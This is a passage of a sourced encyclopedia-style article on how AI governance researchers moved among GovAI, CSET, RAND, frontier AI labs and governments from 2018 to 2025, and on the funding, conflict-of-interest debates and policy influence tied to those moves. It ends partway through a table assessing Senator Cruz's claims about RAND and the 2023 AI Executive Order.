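# Staff movement among GovAI, CSET, RAND, frontier labs and governments, 2018 to 2025

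## The organisations, their shared funder and the number of people who moved

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. From 2018 to 2025, a small group of researchers in this field moved repeatedly between GovAI, a research centre in Oxford; CSET and RAND, two American think tanks; the companies that build the most capable AI models; and government bodies in Washington and London. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded GovAI, CSET and RAND. The moves attracted attention because some of these researchers later advised on early government policy for advanced AI, and critics objected that so few people and one large donor had so much influence.

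### The organisations

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the oldest organisation in this group devoted wholly to AI governance. According to GovAI, it began at Yale University in 2016 under Allan Dafoe, became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It publishes research, advises governments and companies, and trains newcomers. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe counted five full-time researchers and one and a half project manager posts, shared by Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung.

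While at Oxford, GovAI was based at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to humanity's long-run survival from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that writes analysis for officials who deal with technology and national security. It opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Matheny later became president of RAND, a far larger non-profit research organisation that dates from 1948 and does much of its work for the US government.

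A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, began in London in 2010, and OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. These companies employ governance researchers to write safety policies and deal with governments. The newest government employer is Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which ministers set up in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

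All of them needed people who could follow the technical side of AI and also write something an official or an executive could act on. There were few such people in 2018, and demand rose sharply after 2022. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that governments and companies were "struggling to hire or train the experts they need". He described half of GovAI's mission as to "develop and place AI governance talent". By that account, a researcher who leaves for a ministry or a lab is a success for GovAI.

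### What counts as a move

Some moves were ordinary job changes. Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Many other people kept their old affiliation when they took on a new one. GovAI's *Annual Report 2019* lists Remco Zwetsloot as "GovAI & CSET" and Miles Brundage as "GovAI & OpenAI". The pattern was much wider a year later, when the *Annual Report 2020* listed Zwetsloot, Carrick Flynn and Helen Toner as GovAI affiliates working at CSET, Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe as affiliates at OpenAI, and Teddy Collins and Andrew Trask as affiliates at DeepMind. GovAI then had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators.

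*The Windfall Clause*, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to share extremely large profits, had six authors. GovAI listed all six in 2019 without outside employers. Its 2020 report gives three of them a second affiliation: O'Keefe at OpenAI, Flynn at CSET and Peter Cihon at the software company GitHub. A count of departures alone would therefore miss much of the contact between these organisations. The listings don't show when the three moved, and an affiliate's title doesn't indicate pay, hours or duties.

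GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a five-member board that includes Toner, by then CSET's director of strategy, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct management scientist at RAND.

A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, after which the person is expected to return. GovAI sent staff on secondment to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, the year of the first global AI Safety Summit. By the end of 2024 it had also seconded people to UK AISI and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where two of them worked in the Strategic Foresight Unit.

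In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a federal agency to borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit, usually for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. A person on an IPA assignment does government work under federal ethics rules but remains an employee of the home organisation. The agency and the home organisation negotiate how to split the cost, and the agency may pay all, part or none of the salary. A non-profit, and indirectly its donor, can therefore end up paying for work inside government, and much of the later criticism concerns this possibility.

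Funded fellowships, in which a programme selects people, trains them and pays for a period in a government office or a think tank, raise a similar question. The best-known example in this group is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot helped to found. Horizon is also an example of the last kind of move, in which someone leaves to start a new organisation. GovAI reports that a member of its first group of Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts, also started one, for AI governance dialogues between American and Chinese researchers.

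### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has close links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement prioritises catastrophic risks from AI.

The foundation explained its reasoning most fully in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page for the grant that launched CSET. Its staff expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent. They thought national security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races, and they wanted those officials to have better advice. Training people for "key roles within the policy community" was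 among CSET's stated goals from the start. The staff also worried that CSET might draw regulators' attention too early, and wrote that the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, so they would need to reconsider if he left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, but that August the foundation made a second large grant, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* puts at $38.92 million. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation and publishes matching grant pages.) An article on CSET's website gives $42 million for the same round, but the funder's figure is preferable.

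The other grants also supported recruitment. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, part of the 2018 award was to help FHI keep and attract staff for GovAI, then one of its programmes. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the award the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. RAND received the money as gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He put part of the first, described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, into a new technology policy training programme. The same programme appears in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* six months later and in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. For GovAI, Good Ventures' *Centre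 for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* and *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* both mention a "talent pipeline" among the purposes.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | July 2018 | Up to £13.43 million over three years ($12.25 million committed) | AI, biosecurity, long-run strategy, training | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
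| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2020 | $450,000 | Visiting researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2024 | $3.5 million in three grants | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $3.44 million in two grants | General support, field-building | Open Philanthropy |
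| GovAI | June 2025 | $2.8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $7.5 million in two gifts | Emerging technology, including policy training | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
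| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four purposes as October 2023 | Good Ventures |

CSET's three grants total about $102 million. The gifts to RAND in the table total $32 million, and Open Philanthropy gave it a further $14 million for biosecurity. GovAI received at least $15.8 million, including an earlier field-building grant of $2.54 million and two small awards on Open Philanthropy's list. FHI's eight grants total about $20.4 million on the same list, and most were for work other than AI governance.

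GovAI and CSET also had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, according to its *Georgetown University*, and GovAI has received money from Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. RAND's relationship with Open Philanthropy predates its AI funding. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 to study marijuana legalisation in Vermont, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. Still, in 2024 GovAI named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date, and CSET could hardly have opened on the same scale without Open Philanthropy's money.

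The grants created many of the posts that people moved into and paid for some of the training that prepared them, but they do not show that the foundation chose who moved where. The grants also make it harder to attribute a policy change to one person's career, because the money, the colleagues and the research agenda often arrived together.

### How many people

The best published numbers on this movement are for GovAI's three-month fellowship. It took five people in its first summer, 2019, and 12 in 2022, then grew rapidly.

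| Year | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | Over 250 |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 |

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The larger number is probably right, because it fits the chapter's growth rates. A rise of 125% on 36 gives 81, and the 100 or so places planned for 2026 would be "nearly 25%" more than 81 but about 35% more than 74.

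Applications per place rose from roughly 28 in 2023 to about 270 in 2024. Applying takes little effort, so the rise is weak evidence about how many qualified people there were, but it does mean GovAI could be extremely selective.

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni were in longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest were in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, in which GovAI includes AI safety work outside governance. Since 2023, it has named destinations including UK AISI, RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and the US Senate. These lists don't show how many alumni went to each employer, and GovAI has a strong incentive to pick impressive ones because it is writing for donors.

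The 60% is also GovAI's own figure, given without the number of alumni behind it. A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group, since someone chosen over a couple of hundred other applicants was likely to do well in the field anyway. GovAI could learn a lot by following the applicants it nearly accepted. Instead, it has an alumni survey, described in its 2024 report. The average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%, but respondents could only guess how they would have done without it.

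*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a rough outside count by Christopher Clay, uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine AI safety and governance programmes, 118 of them from GovAI. Of the GovAI group, 24, or about a fifth, had done at least one other fellowship. Fifteen had done one before GovAI and 12 had done one after, with some counted in both groups. Thirteen had links with ERA, another of the nine programmes. Some of the movement is therefore from one training scheme to another, and adding up each scheme's alumni would count some people twice.

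Clay estimated that around 80% of all fellows were still working in AI safety, most of them in non-profits. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He called the results directional. His data omit anyone who did not list a fellowship on LinkedIn, he extracted them partly with AI tools, and he had no formal definition of "working in AI safety". The 80% is not comparable with GovAI's 60%, because it covers a wider field and eight other programmes, and was not measured at a fixed interval after the fellowship. Clay also did not establish how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship.

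None of these figures is a count of moves between GovAI, CSET, RAND, the labs and the two governments. They measure the supply of newcomers, most of them early in their careers, whereas the claims about influence on policy concern a handful of better-known people. For those claims the evidence has to come from individual careers, and it can reach four levels:

1. The person held a post. A staff page or an announcement is enough to establish this, and it says nothing about what the person did there.
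2. The person worked on a particular policy. Anderljung, for example, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a documented role in a process with many participants.
3. A text or a decision can be traced to the person. This takes something specific, such as a proposal that appears first in their paper and then in a rule, or an official who names them as its source. A citation in testimony to Congress, which GovAI reports for one of its 2023 papers, falls short of this unless a decision followed from it.
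4. The policy would not have happened, or would have looked different, without them. Showing this means ruling out that a colleague with the same training, views and funder would have done much the same in the same chair. In a network whose members so often shared all three, that is very hard to do.

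## Carrick Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot: from Oxford to CSET, then a campaign and a fellowship programme

Carrick Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot were among the first researchers to go from the Oxford centre to Washington. Both worked at CSET in its early years and kept a GovAI affiliation while there. They then tried to get technical knowledge into government. Flynn ran for Congress in 2022 and lost. Zwetsloot helped start the Horizon fellowship programme that year, and its fellows have since worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

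### From superintelligence to chips and visas

Flynn trained as a lawyer at Yale and worked for public interest organisations in Africa and Asia before he became GovAI's founding assistant director, according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*. At Oxford he wrote with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, about public policy for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). At CSET he wrote about questions much closer to the work of serving officials: which American export controls on AI technology would work, how to keep China reliant on democratic countries for advanced chips, and how to compare the data available to the American and Chinese militaries. The chip briefs were an early step towards the export controls of 2022.

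Zwetsloot studied political science at Yale and international relations at Oxford. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months before joining the team that launched CSET. He placed the OpenAI job after his PhD, but CSIS (2021), the Washington think tank that hired him after CSET, said he was still completing the degree. He probably meant that he took the job after his years of full-time study.

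In early 2019 he published an article with Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, on what they called structural risk. They argued that AI can raise the danger of war or accident by changing the incentives of rival states and companies, even when nobody misuses a system and none malfunctions. At CSET he led a team of analysts who studied the AI and semiconductor workforce and produced more than a dozen reports.

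Their best-known finding at CSET was that more than 80% of international students who earned AI doctorates at American universities stayed in the country for at least five years. Zwetsloot used such figures to dispute Senator Tom Cotton's claim that many Chinese students were taking advanced AI training home. He and his colleague Zachary Arnold also opposed banning Chinese science students, arguing that American innovation depended on foreign talent. The figure supports their position on where graduates live, but it is weaker evidence on whether technology leaks to China, since a small number of people could be enough for that. It also describes students who arrived under earlier visa rules.

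The change of subject reflected the change of audience, since officials in 2020 had decisions to make about visas and exports but none about superintelligence. It is harder to tell whether the two men's own priorities also changed, because someone worried about superintelligence could have good reasons to study who makes the chips and who can use them. CSIS noted that White House reports, congressional testimony and the National Security Commission on AI had cited Zwetsloot's work, but it named no visa rule or other policy decision that followed from it.

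### The 2022 primary in Oregon

Oregon gained a sixth seat in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census. Flynn, who grew up in the state and moved back in 2020, announced on 1 February 2022 that he would seek the Democratic nomination for the new seat, according to the EA Forum.

AI hardly featured in Flynn's campaign. In his survey for Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*, he gave his priorities as green jobs, recovery from COVID and the prevention of future pandemics. The closest he came to his CSET work was a promise that workers in Oregon would make some of the world's most sophisticated technology. In *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, VanderHart (2022) reported that Flynn had studied pandemics since 2015 and had helped to write a policy that made it into a White House proposal. Congress left the plan out of its 2021 infrastructure bill, and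 Flynn gave that as a main reason for running.

Most of the money behind Flynn came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the most prominent effective altruists. He financed Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. It spent more than $11 million on Flynn and, in the final days, over $800,000 on attacks against his main rival, state representative Andrea Salinas, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). House Majority PAC, which is close to the House Democratic leadership and rarely takes sides in primaries, added about $1 million. Six of the other candidates condemned its decision to back Flynn in a joint statement.

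Flynn also had help from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, his former boss at Oxford, who was by then making biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. In a post on an effective altruism forum, Snyder-Beattie urged readers to donate if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million in donations. Flynn's own campaign had raised about $830,000 by late April, most of it from outside Oregon.

Flynn told VanderHart that he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried or to anyone at the super PAC. Matt West, another candidate, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that Flynn's campaign had given the super PAC special access to video footage. The campaign denied the allegation, and Flynn's spokesman said that Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met (Michigan Public, 2022).

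Salinas won the primary on 17 May with twice as many votes as Flynn, and won the seat in November. The vote totals below come from Ballotpedia. The spending figures come from Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) and combine spending by each candidate's campaign and the super PACs that backed it.

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Spending per vote |
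|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% | $101 |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% | $1,217 |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% | $367 |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% | $41 |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% | $198 |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% | $80 |

Willamette Week placed West sixth, but he finished fifth, so it apparently used an incomplete count. It also put total spending on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, or about $1,070 for each of his final votes. By either figure, Flynn was by far the most expensive candidate per vote.

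Supporters and local critics agreed that Flynn had needed a record in Oregon. *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s congressional bid*, a forum post by a supporter who had donated the legal maximum, listed his lack of local allies, his inexperience as a speaker and his recent return to the state. The supporter thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first, and pointed out that several more experienced candidates backed by Bankman-Fried elsewhere had won or were likely to, even though their opponents had also called them tools of the crypto industry. The supporter also thought that Flynn's links to effective altruism had done him little harm, but that his link to crypto had hurt him badly.

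Willamette Week's reporters wrote that Flynn had never campaigned in any traditional sense. He had not tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he had angered environmentalists by attacking protections for the northern spotted owl. In a reply to the forum post, a co-chair of the county Democrats' campaign committee wrote that voters never learned what he had done or what he stood for. She counted fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. She argued that donors who cared about pandemics would have achieved more by taking their case to Salinas.

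Her advice looks better supported than the forum author's most hopeful claim, a guess that over 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they dedicated themselves to it locally. Flynn had several times Salinas's money behind him but won half as many votes as she did. One primary is weak evidence about how experts do as candidates, and weaker evidence about AI experts, because Flynn campaigned on other grounds. His campaign would also be hard to repeat, because FTX's collapse that November ended its founder's campaign funding.

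### How Horizon selects, places and pays its fellows

Zwetsloot moved from CSET to CSIS in October 2021 to continue his research on the technology workforce. He had already encountered the same shortage while recruiting for CSET in 2019. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he saw applicants who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, so think tanks tended to hire policy specialists and teach them some AI. He found few programmes where he could send the technical applicants.

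Zwetsloot had no non-profit of his own and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a fellowship. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. The fellowship, Horizon, then became a separate organisation, which Zwetsloot and Joan Gass lead as co-executive directors, according to fundsforNGOs.

The basic design has changed little since. Horizon's call for its 2027 class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), sets out the steps:

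1. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. They need knowledge of a technology but no policy experience.
2. Those who get in take part-time remote training from January to March, on how the federal government works and how to write memos for it, and finish with a weekend in Washington.
3. In April and May fellows choose which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them to prepare for interviews, and the host decides whether to take them.
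4. Fellows start full-time work, usually in the summer, for six months at junior level or a year at the higher levels, with a possible second term. Horizon pays the salary and the host organisation directs and supervises the work.

Base pay for Horizon's 2027 class is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows may go only to think tanks. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he did not want Horizon to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

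By early 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. The advertisement gives a placement rate of 100%. According to the 2027 call, "nearly 100%" of fellows find a host, and over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. An earlier evaluation, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put both placement and retention at 100% when there had been a little over 50 fellows.

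Founders Pledge, which advises donors, also interviewed fellows and outsiders. The fellows said Horizon had affected their decisions to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers. The published rates, like GovAI's alumni figures, have no comparison group, and Horizon pays for the first year of the careers it counts.

Horizon's income has become harder to trace as it has grown. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, whose donors can recommend grants without being named in public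 records, so such filings don't show how much Horizon still depends on its first funder. Horizon says that it takes no government or corporate money and refuses donors who want particular policy outcomes.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, as the Senate prepared to legislate on AI, Bordelon (2023) examined who was paying for the new experts in Congress in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, the departments of Defense, Homeland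 Security and State, and for RAND and CSET. At least two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief members where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary because he thought it could hide where the money came from. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

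Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even during Horizon's incubation. He also rejected the idea that money motivated the foundation's funders or grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

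These replies partly answer the charge of financial self-interest. They are weaker against Stretton's broader point, because a foundation can have strong policy interests without expecting a profit, and Open Philanthropy openly had them. Bordelon also found an August 2022 document in which the foundation said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, the foundation welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. This suggests that the search was not entirely neutral, at least for the first class, though the criteria fell well short of a test of belief.

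Other critics worried more about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern with catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would give AI its attention only once, so time spent on remote dangers would leave less for present ones.

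Levine replied that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its concerns, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than small ones. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows' subjects included audits of AI tools for equity, which address the kind of present harm Raji had in mind. In a later Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that funded staff were skewing the discussion of AI safety. Their testimony matters because they were taking part in the debate, but none of these accounts measures how Congress divided its time before and after the fellows arrived.

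### What the fellows did to bills

Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence for this was a web page on which Open Philanthropy said fellows would help to draft legislation, together with their posts and their presence at the forum. The offices gave him less to go on:

| Office | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
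| Heinrich | The fellow always works under senior aides |
| Young | The fellow covers biosecurity and has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Rounds | No reply |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired them |

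Offices have an obvious reason to play down the role of an aide paid with outside money. But the Commerce Committee's reply is the most specific, and it concerns an act that became law in August 2022, more than a year before Politico's report.

The Washington Examiner returned to the question in November 2025 and found a more suggestive case. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. In its profiles of fellows, Horizon credits one with "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and says another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers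 them. By the newspaper's count, nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

Some Horizon fellows may well have drafted legislation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff describes helping to research, draft and build support for a Senate bill on AI literacy while on a much older fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. No comparable public account connects a Horizon fellow to a particular clause. The evidence therefore shows only that fellows held these posts and that some worked on relevant policy, which are the first two of the four levels.

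Their influence on what members heard may well have been greater. Irwin (2026) reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is …* that, as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI. In an office without such an aide, a fellow with technical training could decide which experts got meetings and which risks went into briefings, and very little of that would show up in the text of a bill.

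## Jason Matheny and Lennart Heim: two routes to RAND

Jason Matheny ran CSET from its opening, served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and became president of RAND in July 2022. He entered government near the top, while most Horizon fellows entered as junior or mid-level staff. He worked there with people he had known at CSET or would meet again at RAND. Lennart Heim came to RAND from GovAI, where he had risen from trainee to staff researcher in about two years. He worked on compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and data centres, or information about them, as a policy tool.

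### Matheny, Buchanan and Alstott in the White House

Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. His hires included Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed CSET's CyberAI project. Buchanan came on an IPA assignment, and Matheny tasked him with helping to write the Biden administration's AI policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the freedom of information request that made the hiring records public.

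Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, rather than CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy.

The newspaper also raised the question of whose interests he served. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later supported export controls on chips, which Buchanan had worked on. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that such staff might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

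Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He noted that President Trump had also used IPA assignments to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner accepted that ties to CSET did not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Some critics object to that kind of support because it can give one set of opinions more weight in government without changing anybody's mind. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

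Jeff Alstott also worked with Matheny in the White House. By April 2023 he was at RAND, where he became director of its centre for technology and security policy. Such moves were common. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, looked up 35 former Biden staff who had dealt with AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

### From CSET's briefs to the October 2022 chip rules

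In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. CSET researchers had been writing about such measures since 2020. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why AI developers need specialised chips, and Khan and Carrick Flynn wrote about how to keep China reliant on democracies for advanced chips. Also in 2020, Buchanan gave the name "AI triad" to the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power.

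Parts of the path from these briefs to the rules are well documented. Hiring records show that Buchanan worked in the White House, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's chip restrictions. Matheny's responsibilities also covered the subject, but he left about four months before the rules came out. Neither the records nor the press accounts connect a particular CSET paper to a particular provision.

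The ideas also match only partly. A plan to keep China dependent on foreign chips works only if China can keep buying at least some of them, whereas the 2022 rules cut off the best ones. CSET's work probably helped officials see chips as a point of leverage, but it is much less clear that they would have missed this without CSET.

People often confuse the 2022 rules with a later one. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world and gave close allies much easier access. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The controls on China remained, although the Washington Examiner wrote that the administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which could suggest otherwise. Anthropic's letter in favour of export controls also dates from 2025, more than two years after the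 original rules, so it shows that the company agreed with the policy but not that it asked for it.

Chip controls have outlasted the officials who introduced them, though the Trump administration has since both loosened and tightened the rules. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Eleven months later, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on sales to third-party data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reported that the new rule gave the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers needed more safeguards.

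Experts still disagree about how well the controls work. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis credits equipment controls with holding back SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Even on very generous assumptions about production, it puts the computing power of Huawei's AI chips at about 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Both could be right, since a country can build a few excellent models and still lack the chips to run them at scale.

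### RAND and the AI Executive Order

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND, Alstott sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the billionaire Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of the most advanced systems. He wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said the proposal was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet.

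Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was unfinished. He also said that RAND had strict rules against influence by funders and that the new money did not affect its recommendations. Matheny publicly supported licensing before the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about threats from advanced technology. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

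President Biden signed the AI Executive Order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. Companies did not need a licence to train or release a model, so the order stopped well short of Alstott's April proposal.

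In December 2023 Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND, probably Alstott, and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ mainly in degree, since recommendations written as legal text are also drafts.

Cruz raised the matter in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked Matheny to provide within two weeks a detailed account of RAND's role, the names of everyone there who had worked on the order, and a list of relevant federal grants and contracts. Some claims in the letter are well supported, but others are much weaker.

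| Cruz's claim | Evidence he gave | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| RAND helped to draft the order | Politico's account of remarks by Matheny and of RAND's reply | Both sides accept that RAND contributed; they dispute how much |
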